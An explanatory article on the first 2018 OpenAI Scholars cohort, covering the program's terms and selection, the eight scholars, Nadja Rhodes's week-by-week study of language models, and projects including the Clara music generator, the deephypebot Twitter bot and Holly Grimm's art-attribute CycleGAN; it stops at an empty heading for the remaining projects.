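# The first OpenAI Scholars cohort of 2018 and its projects

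## The program and the eight scholars, from OpenAI's own announcements

The OpenAI Scholars program paid people from groups underrepresented in science and engineering to independently study deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind most of today's AI systems. OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later built ChatGPT, was a non-profit research institute less than three years old when it started the program in 2018. It ran four classes between 2018 and 2021. The eight members of the first class studied through the summer of 2018 and presented their projects at OpenAI's office that September.

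### Terms and aims

OpenAI opened applications for six to ten places on 6 March 2018. Each scholar would receive $7,500 a month for three months and $25,000 in Amazon Web Services credits to pay for the computing power that deep learning needs. Each would also have a mentor, who would spend at least an hour a week with them on video calls, answer questions by chat or email, and help design their project. Eight people eventually took part, so the stipends came to $180,000 and the credits had a face value of $200,000.

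In return, the scholars had to study full-time and write a weekly blog post on what they had learned, which materials had helped and what questions they had. They also had to complete an open-source project by the end of the program. They could work from home anywhere in a US time zone, and those in the San Francisco Bay Area could have a desk at OpenAI. Nadja Rhodes, one of the eight, lived elsewhere but recalls in *Advice on OpenAI Scholars* (2018) that she visited San Francisco a couple of times and that OpenAI welcomed the visits.

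OpenAI gave two reasons for the program. First, it said that the people who build advanced AI must be diverse if the systems are to benefit everyone. It hoped to hire some of the scholars, but its stated aim was to improve diversity in the field at large. Second, there was a gap in the existing routes into AI research. Company residencies and OpenAI's own Fellows program (a separate six-month apprenticeship for people moving into AI from other fields) required some machine-learning experience and a longer commitment, and people with families or other obligations often could not move to the Bay Area for one. Rhodes's case fits this account. She had applied to several corporate AI residencies without success, according to Synced's *OpenAI Scholars Initiative Promotes Diversity in AI* (2018).

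OpenAI is known for its concern about the risks of advanced AI, but it did not ask the scholars to work on AI safety. The subject does not appear in the eligibility rules or selection criteria, and scholars could choose any topic within deep learning. The program was connected to OpenAI's mission through the people it would bring into the field.

### Selection

Applicants had to belong to an underrepresented group in science and engineering, a term OpenAI did not define further. They also needed US work authorization and had to live in a US time zone, be reasonably comfortable programming in Python, and know enough mathematics to follow two introductory articles, one on calculus and one on linear algebra. People who needed to brush up could still apply. OpenAI did not require a degree and pointed out that many of its own employees had no PhD.

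OpenAI listed three criteria for choosing among eligible applicants. The first was impact, meaning whether the grant and the mentor would let the applicant achieve something they otherwise couldn't. The second was self-motivation and communication, since scholars were supposed to encourage others to learn deep learning too. The third was technical skill, because OpenAI reasoned that a stronger background would leave more of the summer for deep learning.

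Applications closed on 31 March, less than four weeks after they opened. More than 700 people applied and OpenAI accepted eight, or about 1.1%. OpenAI reported that it had reviewed every application against a standardized list of criteria "for maximal fairness", but did not publish the list or the weights with that statement. It summarized its choice as "strong technical aptitude, interesting personal stories, and demonstrated self-starter initiative". The summary does not mention the applicant's need for the grant, which OpenAI had listed first in March.

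Six of the eight scholars were women and none was a white man, according to Synced. Larissa Schiavo, who led the program, told Synced that it looked beyond universities because people of color are more likely to become engineers than to spend five years on a doctorate, while machine learning had drawn mostly on people with traditional academic backgrounds. A program for working programmers could reach people whom doctoral recruitment missed.

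The program probably began on Monday 4 June, though OpenAI's announcements disagree slightly. The March announcement set the dates as 4 June to 31 August, while the later introduction of the class gives Friday 1 June as the start. Rhodes remembers 13 weeks of study, which matches the span from 4 June to Friday 31 August, and she published her first weekly report on Friday 8 June.

### Deep learning in brief

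A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training sets these weights. For each example, the network produces an output, a formula measures the error, and every weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces it. The outputs improve over many examples. Deep learning uses networks with several layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Calculus gives the direction of each step, and linear algebra describes the arithmetic inside each layer, which is why the two articles are on OpenAI's list.

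A language model assigns probabilities to the next item in a sequence, such as a character, a word or a musical note. Rhodes explains the idea in *OpenAI Scholar, Week 1* (2018) with a model that has no neural network and is small enough to work through by hand. It predicts each character from the previous two, and its entire training text is "This is the remix." In that phrase, an "s" followed by a space occurs twice, once before an "i" and once before a "t", so the model gives each of those letters a probability of one half. Every other pair of characters has only one possible next character.

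The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps. To reproduce the training phrase, the model must pick "i" at the first fork and "t" at the second, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The shorter "This the remix." needs only one choice and has a probability of 1/2. The model can also produce "This is is the remix.", with a probability of 1/8, because two characters of memory are too few to show that "is" has already appeared. A longer memory makes the output more sensible, but with so little text it also makes the model more likely to copy its training text.

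An LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps, so an early note in a piece can affect the probabilities of a much later one. Christine McLeavey Payne, another of the scholars, told the interviewer Sanyam Bhutani that at each step her own music model estimates how likely every note is, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. She said that raising the randomness may make the music seem more creative, but the patterns still come from the training data.

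Two other methods recur in the scholars' work. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a player in a video game, receives rewards for the results of its actions. Training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely, without anyone supplying the correct move. A generative adversarial network (GAN), as VentureBeat describes it in its report on the scholar Holly Grimm's work, pairs a generator network, which produces samples such as images, with a discriminator network, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two train against each other until, ideally, the discriminator can no longer tell the difference.

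### The eight scholars

OpenAI (2018) introduced the class on 25 July, when the scholars were more than halfway through the summer. The profiles record each scholar's interests at that point, and several projects later changed direction.

**Christine McLeavey Payne**, listed as Christine Payne, graduated from Princeton with a degree in physics as co-valedictorian of her class, then studied neuroscience and medicine at Stanford. She is also a classical pianist, and she left science for some years to play chamber music with members of the San Francisco Symphony. She became interested in machine learning while writing a program that followed her eyes and turned the pages of her sheet music. In July she was using a soccer simulation to study teamwork and communication between agents.

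**Dolapo Martins** had recently graduated from the University of Maryland, College Park, and was interested in computing, linguistics and classical philology. She wanted to build machines that learn language as a child does, and models to help decipher ancient scrolls such as those from Herculaneum. She was about to start graduate school at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where she planned to earn a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in linguistics.

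**Hannah Davis**, a programmer and musician in New York, had created TransProse, a program that identifies the emotions in a piece of writing and composes music with a similar tone. An orchestra had performed another of her works, based on the sentiment of articles about technology over time, at the Louvre, according to *Hannah Davis*, NYU Tisch's profile from her spring 2018 residency there. She was interested in what she called "subjective data" and in building unusual datasets for machine learning.

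**Holly Grimm** is a Navajo software developer and painter. She was studying reinforcement learning and wanted to use it to make art. By July she had trained an agent to play the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* with Rainbow, a method that combines several improvements to an earlier algorithm for learning which actions lead to reward.

**Ifu Aniemeka**, a software engineer from Chicago, named machine locomotion and the medical uses of machine learning as her main interests. Her profile, the shortest of the eight, lists no employer or degree but mentions Muay Thai and a blog that often refers to the television series *Westworld*.

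**Munashe Shumba** came from Zimbabwe, studied computer engineering at Brown University and worked as a software engineer at Goldman Sachs. He then spent several years at Google, where he advised big publishing companies on web technology and led a software effort that supported online advertising. Just before the program he founded Everyday AI, a company making AI tools for small and medium-sized businesses, and he took leave from it for the summer. He aimed to explain new deep-learning techniques in non-technical language.

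**Nadja Rhodes**, originally from Maryland, was a software engineer at Microsoft in Seattle. She had joined an effort there to use machine learning in OneNote, the company's note-taking software, which led her to apply to the Scholars program. She studied language modelling, with the goal of generating text creatively.

**Sophia Arakelyan** danced ballet professionally for more than 15 years, in countries including Russia, Switzerland and France, until an injury ended her career. She then became a reporter in the Moscow office of *BusinessWeek*, where she covered technology and finance and won a national journalism award for one article. Later she worked as a writer with AI start-ups in Silicon Valley. Her profile does not give a subject for her summer work.

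| Scholar | Technical background before June 2018 | Mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Christine McLeavey Payne | Physics degree; online courses in machine learning and deep learning | Karthik Narasimhan |
| Dolapo Martins | About to begin graduate study in computer science | Geoffrey Irving |
| Hannah Davis | Programmer; creator of TransProse | Not found |
| Holly Grimm | Software developer | Christy Dennison |
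| Ifu Aniemeka | Software engineer | Not found |
| Munashe Shumba | Computer engineering degree; Goldman Sachs and Google | Not found |
| Nadja Rhodes | Software engineer at Microsoft; two online courses in machine learning | Natasha Jaques |
| Sophia Arakelyan | Had completed machine-learning projects | Alec Radford |

OpenAI presented the eight as newcomers and hoped that their progress would show "how accessible machine learning is". They were new to deep learning, but most could already program, and OpenAI called them experienced software developers. Some had already begun studying the subject. Rhodes had taken Andrew Ng's machine-learning course and the practical deep-learning course from fast.ai, a group that teaches the subject to programmers. Payne had taken only one computer science course for credit, but she had a strong background in mathematics and had worked through Ng's courses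 and the fast.ai sequence. The scholars were also picked from more than 700 applicants and paid to study full-time, so their progress is weak evidence of how accessible the field is to people in general. It is better evidence that capable programmers and scientists could enter deep learning without a doctorate in it.

The mentors came "from OpenAI and the community", as OpenAI had announced in March, although Synced reported that every scholar had an OpenAI researcher as mentor. Rhodes's mentor, Natasha Jaques, came from the community. The University of Illinois' profile *Natasha Jaques* describes her as a doctoral candidate at MIT who had been an OpenAI Scholars mentor. Grimm's mentor, Christy Dennison, worked at OpenAI. Grimm thanks Dennison "from OpenAI" in *Training on Art Composition Attributes to Influence CycleGAN Art Generation*, the paper that grew out of Grimm's project.

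### Later classes and the promised case study

OpenAI (2018) invited applications for a second class on 11 October and noted that the first had already led to hires at OpenAI. The stipend, the credits and the three-month length stayed the same. OpenAI dropped impact on the applicant from the criteria, moved technical skill to the top, and made the ability to build a community a separate criterion. It now preferred people who could attend in person, and it guaranteed each scholar an interview for a full-time job. Four days before the call for applications, Rhodes had written that OpenAI could do more to prepare scholars for the job market. OpenAI (2019) chose eight of 550 applicants for the second class, or about 1.5%.

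For the third class, in 2020, OpenAI (2019) lengthened the program to four months and again planned for eight people. OpenAI's later list of final projects has seven names, and Jaques and Radford were again among the mentors. In July 2020, OpenAI (2020) invited applications for a fourth class, offering ten places for six months, running into 2021, with a set curriculum instead of independent study plans.

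OpenAI also planned a case study of the first cohort, which it mentioned in July 2018. When the program ended, OpenAI promised to release the study "in upcoming months" to help other organizations start similar programs. A search for the study did not find it.

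## Study plans and weekly blogs

OpenAI set no curriculum for the first class. Each scholar wrote a syllabus and revised it over the summer. They worked about 40 hours a week, according to Synced, first on basic skills and then on a project. Nadja Rhodes's blog is the fullest surviving record of that work. She posted roughly once a week and linked to the code in many of her posts.

Such posts are good evidence of what a scholar studied, in what order, and what they found hard, but weaker evidence of how much they learned. OpenAI (2018) required the scholars to write them in public, and their readers included a possible employer. Rhodes did report missed goals and failed experiments, and she printed the garbled text her models produced, so readers can judge some of her results.

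### Rhodes's syllabus

Rhodes wanted to generate new writing about songs, based on each song's characteristics and on what people had already written about music. She planned eight weeks of study, with one topic a week, and then four weeks for her final project. In the second week she merged two weeks on sequence-to-sequence models into one. She also spread her work on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, over two full weeks. The revised plan was:

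| Week | Plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | Collect data; build a simple language model without a neural network |
| 2 | Train an LSTM on text |
| 3 | Add information about each song to the LSTM's input |
| 4 | Train a sequence-to-sequence variational autoencoder |
| 5 | Classify text; learn about attention |
| 6 | Compare methods of interpreting a model |
| 7 | Explore the autoencoder's vectors; look for bias |
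| 8 | Improve the autoencoder's output with a GAN |

### Weeks 1 to 3: language models

Rhodes took her data from Hype Machine, a site that collects posts from music blogs. She retrieved about 10,000 popular songs from the previous five years and some 80,000 links to posts about them. After she filtered the links and dropped the dead ones, about 30,000 reviews remained, totaling almost four million words.

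Her first model was the character-counting one, and its toy version learns from "This is the remix." With two characters of history, the toy version reproduces that phrase with a probability of 1/4. A third character makes no difference, because "is" and a space come before both the "i" of "is" and the "t" of "the". With four characters, "his" and a space are always followed by "i", while a space, "is" and another space are always followed by "t". Every history then has only one continuation, so the model reproduces the phrase with a probability of 1.

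The real reviews showed the same trade-off. Among the favourite samples Rhodes printed in *OpenAI Scholar, Week 1*, a history of one character gave "thickas M801Qut tod stat fras n in", and a history of eight gave "Serene vocals swell over my words about the track below". With ten characters, the model mostly stitched existing phrases together.

A longer history also requires far more data, as Rhodes explained in *OpenAI Scholar, Week 2* (2018). With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are 900 possible histories of two characters and about 656 billion of eight. Most of them never occur in the training text, and a counting model can't use data about one history to make predictions from another. A neural network can do better because it represents words with similar numbers when they appear in similar contexts.

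Rhodes worked up to the LSTM gradually, using a sample of about 2,000 reviews. Her first recurrent network, a type that carries information from each step to the next, took 24 minutes for one pass through the data. Using a ready-made layer and processing examples in batches cut this to 5.5 seconds, and using fast.ai's software library cut it to about 1.5. The LSTM then made 78 passes in two and a half minutes, but its output still included phrases like "is to be're brand part". She judged it not quite an improvement on the counting model. Textgenrnn, an existing program, produced much more readable text from the same reviews, which renewed her belief that LSTMs could work.

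Rhodes continued the third week's topic into the fourth. She had to modify the fast.ai library before she could feed it information about songs. After a spot check, she doubted the genre labels she had collected, so she used Spotify's "energy" score instead, a number from 0 to 1 for how intense a track sounds. The network represented each word by 300 numbers, and she added the song's energy as the 301st.

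Rhodes reported in *Energy and V.A.E* (2018) that this model had a perplexity of 130 after 50 passes through 15,000 reviews. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 130 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 130 equally likely words. The best models of the time scored between 40 and 70. Rhodes then generated 10,000 words at the highest energy and 10,000 at the lowest. The frequent high-energy words included California and the Caribbean, while the low-energy ones included Germany and Ireland. She called her interpretations "pure speculation", and a few reviews could have produced such differences.

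### Weeks 4 and 5: autoencoders and attention

An LSTM language model estimates p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), the probability of the next word xᵢ given the words before it. Nothing fixes the topic or style of the whole sentence in advance. Rhodes hoped that a variational autoencoder would help with this. One LSTM, the encoder, compresses a sentence into a vector z, and a second, the decoder, rebuilds the sentence from it. The decoder therefore estimates p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, z), and z can hold information about the sentence as a whole. "Variational" means that the encoder produces a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. After training, a user can draw a random z and decode it into a new sentence.

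Her autoencoder rebuilt song titles well but failed on full reviews. It worked again once she split the reviews into sentences, and she used sentences for the rest of the summer. She also decoded points on the straight line between the vectors of two sentences. One point between "it had taken years to believe" and "but it was all lies at the end" decoded to "it was nothing but the weekend". The results did not always make sense, and a second pair of sentences gave "i was hell for a long moment".

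The fifth week's topic, attention, came from machine translation. Without attention, an encoder-decoder translation network must compress the whole source sentence into one vector, which limits how much detail it can keep. With attention, the encoder keeps a vector hⱼ for every source word j. For each output word i, a small network computes a weight αᵢⱼ for every source word, and the decoder receives the weighted average cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ. If the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the first source word supplies most of the information. Self-attention applies the same idea within a single sequence, and the Transformer uses it in place of recurrent networks. Rhodes noted that attention would have spoiled her autoencoder. The decoder could have looked up the original words directly, so training would not have pushed it to use z.

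She had planned to build a text classifier with attention that week. Because she still distrusted her genre labels, she entered a competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, to rate the sentiment of film reviews. She spent most of her time adapting an existing language model to the task. Her entry did not use attention, and it ranked in the top half when she wrote about it.

In *Not Enough Attention* (2018), Rhodes described this as a pattern. She needed about a week to understand the outline of each topic and start on the code, and could only apply it properly the week after. She decided to accept the slower pace instead of feeling every Friday that she had failed.

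### Weeks 6 to 8: interpretability, bias and GANs

Rhodes applied attention a week late, using it to interpret a model. She changed textgenrnn to display its attention weights for each word it generated. In one sample, "a nice reminder of summer", the network gave "reminder" a high weight while generating "of" and "summer". She said she had hand-picked this example. The network also gave surprisingly high weights to the meaningless blank filler at the start of the text, though she had trained the network only briefly. The weights therefore may not reliably show why the model chose a word.

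Rhodes compared attention with two other methods in *Interpreting with Attention and More* (2018). LIME removes words from an input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to those changes. She used it to examine why her film-review classifier had rated "Not once does it come close to being exciting" as neutral. Input gradients use calculus to find how strongly a tiny change in each part of the input would affect the output. She found that they gave very similar explanations to LIME's with much less computation, but that LIME's software was easier to use.

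The next week she built an interactive demonstration of her autoencoder. Each sentence vector had 128 numbers, too many to adjust by hand, so she reduced them to five dials using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. With three settings per dial and five starting sentences, she had to compute 3⁵ × 5 = 1,215 outputs. Many were coherent, but she could not say what any dial controlled.

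In *Interpreting Latent Space and Bias* (2018), she also examined her choice of data, writing that she had picked Hype Machine for convenience because she already used and paid for it. By her original labels, 64% of its popular songs were pop, 15% rap and 0.2% country. The site listed 97 tracks by the pop duo The Chainsmokers and 42 by the rapper Lil Uzi Vert, although she considered their chart records comparable. Her models tended to write "his" and "Berlin-based producer".

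Comparing a few acts gives only weak evidence of bias, and she did not fully trust the labels. But the imbalance remained after she replaced them with Spotify's more detailed genres in August. Of almost 20,000 pieces of writing, 3,799 were then labeled "pop" and 1,452 "rap", though one piece could have several labels.

Week 8 led directly into Rhodes's final project. She studied a GAN that works with a pretrained autoencoder. The GAN's generator learns to produce vectors that the decoder turns into sentences with a chosen quality, such as a descriptive style. Her proposal, *OpenAI Scholar* (2018), set four Friday deadlines in August: a working Twitter bot by the 10th, better models by the 17th, a connected system by the 24th and the finished project by the 31st. Her mentor, Natasha Jaques, would help with design and debugging and introduce her to Jesse Engel, who helped develop the GAN method.

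Rhodes (2018), in *project notes 1*, called it "quite freeing" to have one goal after studying a new topic every week. At a museum exhibit on Chicago blues, she had seen a racist description of the music, which reminded her that some commentary was not worth imitating. She also worried about what she might be enabling, and asked whether realistic text generation would lead to fake reviews, fake news and troll bots. She said she was still grappling with the question.

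### The other scholars' plans

Rhodes kept roughly the same goal all summer, while Christine McLeavey Payne changed hers late. In late July she was still working on her soccer simulation, but by the end of August she had built Clara, a music generator. She did not explain the switch in her interview with Bhutani. She did say that ideas feel jumbled when she starts a subject and make more sense when she returns after a day or a week. Rhodes had noticed a similar delay. Payne also keeps a notebook and summarizes one new thing in it each day, and she said she had learned most about deep learning by teaching it to others.

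Holly Grimm kept her goal of making art but changed her method. In July she was studying improvements to the deep Q-network, a reinforcement-learning method in which a neural network estimates the total future reward from each possible action. Training moves each estimate toward the reward the agent has just received plus the estimated value of its best next action. Rainbow, which she had used to train her *Sonic the Hedgehog* agent, builds on this method.

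OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) had used the game to test whether algorithms could generalize from previous experience. The best results came from tuning or extending existing algorithms, including Rainbow. The top score was 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000. OpenAI's profile of Grimm does not give her agent's score. For her final project, she used a GAN instead of reinforcement learning.

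Munashe Shumba published his plain-language summaries on the blog of his company, Everyday AI, and Ifu Aniemeka wrote about machine learning on her own blog. OpenAI listed some of the topics the class had covered by late July, ranging from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond, to k-nearest neighbours, which labels an example based on the most similar known examples. K-nearest neighbours is a standard beginner's method that uses no neural network, so at least one scholar was also covering the basics of machine learning.

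Searches found none of the summer posts by Payne, Grimm, Shumba or Aniemeka. OpenAI's profiles of Hannah Davis, Dolapo Martins and Sophia Arakelyan describe their interests but include no study plan. Rhodes is therefore the only scholar whose plan can be compared week by week with what she did.

### Rhodes's assessment

Five weeks after the program ended, Rhodes reviewed it in *Advice on OpenAI Scholars*. She wrote that nearly every scholar had drawn up an overambitious syllabus, but that this had generally done no harm because they could adjust their plans as they went. Some had specialized, as she had in language, while others had surveyed deep learning more broadly. She described the program as "quite unstructured" and warned future scholars to expect "mild chaos at times", which she attributed to the program being new.

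Rhodes put mentorship first among the benefits. In week 2, Jaques advised her to aim only for an LSTM that would train. Later, the autoencoder code Rhodes had borrowed could not generate new sentences, and Jaques pointed out that this function was simple to add. In her closing post, *deephypebot* (2018), Rhodes also thanked Jaques for proofreading, whiteboard explanations and introductions to other experts. A friend doing a doctorate in bioscience compared the summer to a laboratory rotation, the trial period that first-year students spend in a research group.

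Her main criticism of OpenAI concerned career advice. She wanted researchers and engineers to tell future scholars directly how to navigate the job market and succeed in industry.

Rhodes also regretted that she had written no tests for her code and had not set aside any reviews early on for evaluating her models. Reserved text helps show whether a model has learned general patterns or memorized its training data, the problem she had met in week 1. By the time she needed a test set for the final project, she had worked with her data too much to use it as one, and she had no time to collect more. Building a complete system also left her less time than she wanted to improve the model. She still considered the summer worthwhile.

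## The final projects

Every scholar had to complete an open-source project by 31 August 2018, and OpenAI reported that all eight did. It then invited the public to a demo day at its San Francisco office on 20 September, where the scholars were to present their work and take questions.

OpenAI recorded talks at the demo day. Plushcap's list of OpenAI's YouTube videos includes six of them. The list dates Munashe Shumba's talk to October 2018 and the other five to July 2020, almost two years after the event. It has no talk by Dolapo Martins or Sophia Arakelyan.

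| Scholar | Project or talk | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| Christine McLeavey Payne | Clara | Interviews, code, talk |
| Nadja Rhodes | deephypebot | Blog posts, code, press report, talk |
| Holly Grimm | Art Composition Attributes Network | Workshop paper, press report, talk |
| Munashe Shumba | "Using Semantic Trees In Place of Sentences" | Talk, probable code repository |
| Hannah Davis | "Generating Emotional Landscapes" | Talk |
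| Ifu Aniemeka | "Physics Net" | Talk |
| Dolapo Martins | Not found | None |
| Sophia Arakelyan | Not found | None |

### Clara

Payne's program composes piano music and duets for violin and piano. She named it after Clara Schumann, the nineteenth-century German pianist and composer. Given the opening of a piece, an LSTM predicts what comes next. The program adds the prediction to the piece and repeats the process.

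In an interview with FloydHub, a company that sold computing services for deep learning, Payne said her classical music came from Classical Archives, a large collection of MIDI files, which store notes and timings instead of recorded sound. The collection is sorted by composer, so she could control which pieces she used and avoid including several pianists' versions of the same piece. She kept some pieces out of training as a validation set. If one version of a sonata had been in the training set and another in the validation set, the model could have done well on the second by memorizing the first.

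She collected jazz files from several other sources. She also transposed the music into different keys by adding the same number to every pitch, which gave her more training examples.

Much of Payne's work went into turning the notes into symbols that a language model could use. She tried two methods. The first, which she called "chordwise", divides a piece into short time steps, such as 4 or 12 per quarter note, and writes one symbol for each step. The symbol is a row of digits with a 1 for every note played at that step and a 0 for every other note. The 88 keys of a piano allow 2⁸⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10²⁶, but Payne found only about 60,000 in her data, and these became the model's vocabulary. To keep it small, she used only 62 pitches, which removed just three notes from the data set.

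In about 40% of the time steps, no new note begins. If all of these steps had the same "rest" symbol, the model could be right 40% of the time by always predicting a rest, and training might never improve on that. Payne therefore replaced the rest symbol with a count of the notes in the previous ten steps, so a rest after a busy passage had a different symbol from a rest after a quiet one. The model could no longer rely on always predicting the same symbol. It also had to keep track of the recent music to get the count right, and Payne noted that a second, related task often makes a model more accurate.

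Her second method, "notewise", has separate symbols for starting a note, ending a note and waiting. In Payne's example, "p20 p32 wait3 endp20 p25 endp32 wait12", pitches 20 and 32 start together and are held for three time steps. Both then end as pitch 25 starts, and pitch 25 is held for twelve steps. For 62 pitches, this method needs 62 start symbols, 62 end symbols and a set of waits, far fewer than 60,000. The model can also build chords that never occur in the training data, which is impossible with a fixed list of chords.

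The chordwise model overfitted, memorizing its training pieces instead of learning general patterns. When Payne gave it the start of a Mozart sonata, it reproduced the rest. It also failed on openings from the validation set. Rhodes had seen the same thing in her first week, when her ten-character model stitched together existing phrases. The notewise model did well on unfamiliar music but had more trouble with long-term structure. Payne hoped to find a way to make a neural network produce a common pattern in which a phrase is played twice, then begins a third time and continues into something longer.

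If the program always chose the most likely next note, the music could get stuck in a short loop, so Payne sometimes used the model's second or third choice. She suggested beam search as a later improvement. This method follows several possible continuations at once. The program would keep the three best, extend each in three ways, and keep the best three of the resulting nine.

Payne published the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. She created the repository on 24 August, a week before the program ended, according to the project's Ecosyste.ms index entry, *musical-neural-net*. The code can generate piano music or violin and piano duets. The "p" in her symbols stands for piano, but she did not explain in the interview how she encoded the violin or how many duets she trained on.

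Payne put samples on a web page called "Human or AI", which she linked to in her interview with Bhutani. The name suggests a listening test in which visitors guess whether a person or a program wrote the music. A search found no results from such a test, and Payne gave no accuracy figures in either interview, so the main evidence for Clara's quality is the samples and her opinion as a professional pianist. She thought Clara was very good at coming up with new patterns, but at some points she would have taken the music in another direction. She thought it would be most useful when a human composer worked with it. She also suggested using it for film scores, since audiences do not expect background music to have a large-scale plan.

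### deephypebot

Rhodes's Twitter bot wrote short comments about songs. Her proposal's goal was "consistently good and entertaining new writing about songs". The finished system combined the variational autoencoder and the GAN she had studied in July with the software needed to run them on a live Twitter account.

She started with the roughly 80,000 links she had collected from Hype Machine. As she explains in *deephypebot*, she kept only English posts that were each about a single song also on Spotify. She also removed by hand stray symbols and text that was not commentary. This left about 20,000 posts, which she split into about 104,500 sentences.

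In the final version of her autoencoder, the decoder receives the sentence vector z and a second vector, a, with information about the song. It therefore estimates p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, z, a), which makes the model a conditional variational autoencoder. In her proposal she had left open whether a would hold Spotify's measurements of the sound or the song's genre, and the finished bot used genre.

A random z can decode into any kind of sentence, including a dull one. Rhodes wanted descriptive, "almost flowery" writing, so she used the latent-constraints GAN (LC-GAN) from her July studies to find suitable vectors. To recognize the style automatically for the GAN, she used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a form of topic modelling. LDA finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts, treats each group as a topic, and describes a text as a mixture of topics. One sentence might be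 80% a topic full of words for sounds and moods, and 20% a topic about tours and release dates.

The LC-GAN was trained in two parts:

- The discriminator learned to predict a sentence's topic mixture from its vectors z and a.
- The generator learned to produce a z that, together with the song's a, the discriminator would rate as having the ideal mixture.

The topic model and the genre labels both limited what the bot could write about. LDA ignores word order, so it can be used to reward descriptive vocabulary but not to check whether a sentence is grammatical or true. Genre was the only information the network had about a song, so it could not distinguish between songs with the same genre labels. Because the bot had no access to the recording, any praise for a song's piano introduction repeated a pattern from other reviews.

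A separate program checked the bot's Twitter timeline every 60 seconds for new posts from the music accounts it followed. When it found a song and artist in a post, it looked up the genre on Spotify and passed this to the network. The network generated several comments, which the program added to a spreadsheet, and Rhodes chose which ones to publish. She had also planned to correct the grammar lightly, but in her final description she mentions only selecting comments. She thought some human supervision was prudent because even a heavily trained network does not always produce good text.

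Synced described the results as "weird but interesting comments". Rhodes picked the published tweets and did not report how many samples she rejected, so the tweets show the bot's best output but not how often it succeeded.

She had intended to measure the model more carefully. Her proposal of 3 August included a permanent split between training and test data, baselines, and perplexity as a measure. But she never had a clean test set because, as she explained in *Advice on OpenAI Scholars*, she had worried about having too little training data to set any aside. She planned to collect a new set of more recent reviews.

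Without a test set, Rhodes could not reliably measure how well the model predicted unfamiliar reviews. A low perplexity on her existing data could have come from memorization. It is also unknown whether the genre information improved the predictions, or whether the LC-GAN produced more descriptive sentences than the autoencoder alone. Rhodes could have tested the LC-GAN without new reviews by asking people to compare sentences generated with and without it, but her overview of the project includes no such comparison.

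Her work was easier to inspect than to score because she released the training code, the bot's software, and a technical paper.

### The Art Composition Attributes Network

Grimm wanted to give artists more control over CycleGAN, a method that makes one set of images look like another. Its best-known examples turn horses into zebras and apples into oranges. It does not need paired training images, such as an apple and an orange photographed in the same position. But the standard method gives the user no setting for qualities such as contrast. Grimm trained a second network to rate those qualities and used its ratings to guide CycleGAN.

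She chose eight attributes for *Training on Art Composition Attributes to Influence CycleGAN Art Generation*. Four describe how much an image varies in texture, shape, size and color, and the others are contrast, repetition, primary color and color harmony. She used them to label 500 images from WikiArt, an online collection of visual art. The labels reflect her own judgement as a painter, and the paper does not compare them with anyone else's.

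Grimm called her rating network the Art Composition Attributes Network (ACAN). It began as ResNet50, a fifty-layer image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. She then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on her own 500 images. Starting from a trained network mattered because 500 images are far too few to train one of this size from scratch.

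ResNet50 has 16 blocks of layers. Early blocks in such networks tend to respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, and later ones to larger shapes and objects. Grimm averaged the output of each block across the image, joined the 16 results into one long vector and scaled it to a standard length. The model calculated eight outputs from this vector, one for each attribute. This meant the ratings could reflect both fine texture and larger forms.

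CycleGAN has two generators. In the fruit example, G turns apples into oranges and F turns oranges into apples. Training tries to reduce three standard losses, which are numbers that measure different kinds of error:

- **Adversarial loss** is high when the discriminator can tell G's oranges from real ones. It pushes G to make convincing oranges.
- **Cycle-consistency loss** is the difference between an apple x and F(G(x)), the same image after it has been turned into an orange and back. It stops G from turning every apple into the same convincing orange.
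- **Identity loss** is the difference between a real orange y and G(y). G should leave an image alone if it is already an orange.

Grimm added eight more losses. The user chooses a target value tₖ for each attribute k. The ACAN then rates the translated image, and the difference between its rating Aₖ(G(x)) and the target becomes a further loss. Leaving out the weights that set the importance of each term, the total is:

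L = L_adversarial + L_cycle + L_identity + Σₖ d(tₖ, Aₖ(G(x)))

Here d measures the difference between two values, and the sum runs over the eight attributes. If the target for contrast is 10 and the ACAN rates an image at 6, the contrast loss is high, and training changes G to produce stronger contrast. The user sets the targets while training CycleGAN, so a different look seems to require retraining.

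Grimm tested the method on apple2orange, a standard set of fruit photographs. These photographs were used to train CycleGAN, while the 500 WikiArt images were used to train the ACAN. VentureBeat mistakenly described the WikiArt images as part of apple2orange.

The paper's evidence consists of pictures. Grimm shows an apple translated with low and high settings for contrast, color, texture and repetition, and with three kinds of color harmony. The paper has no matching examples for the other three of the eight attributes (shape, size and primary color), although VentureBeat mentions changes to shape and size in its account of her results. It also reports that mostly orange images were translated into ones in the complementary colors blue and cyan.

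Grimm concluded in the paper that the ACAN could learn all eight attributes from 500 images, but in the blog post quoted by VentureBeat she wrote more cautiously that the system "appears to have been able to distinguish" them. The paper does not give the ACAN's accuracy on artworks outside its training data, and no viewers rated the translated images. Independent ratings by people would have been better evidence than scores from the ACAN, because G had been trained to satisfy the ACAN and might have learned to raise its ratings in ways that people would not notice.

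Grimm was most surprised that some of the translated photographs looked painted. She attributed this to the ACAN, which is plausible because the ACAN had been fine-tuned on art, but the paper does not include the same photographs translated by CycleGAN without the ACAN.

The paper appeared at a creativity workshop at NeurIPS 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, in Montréal. Grimm also used the method in her own art. According to *La Fonda*, AI Art Online's gallery page for one of the resulting works, she trained CycleGAN on her watercolor life drawings and then on her paintings. She found that this preserved complex compositions, while GANs often spread similar detail over the whole image. For future work, she suggested heat maps showing which parts of an image had affected each rating.

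### The other five projects

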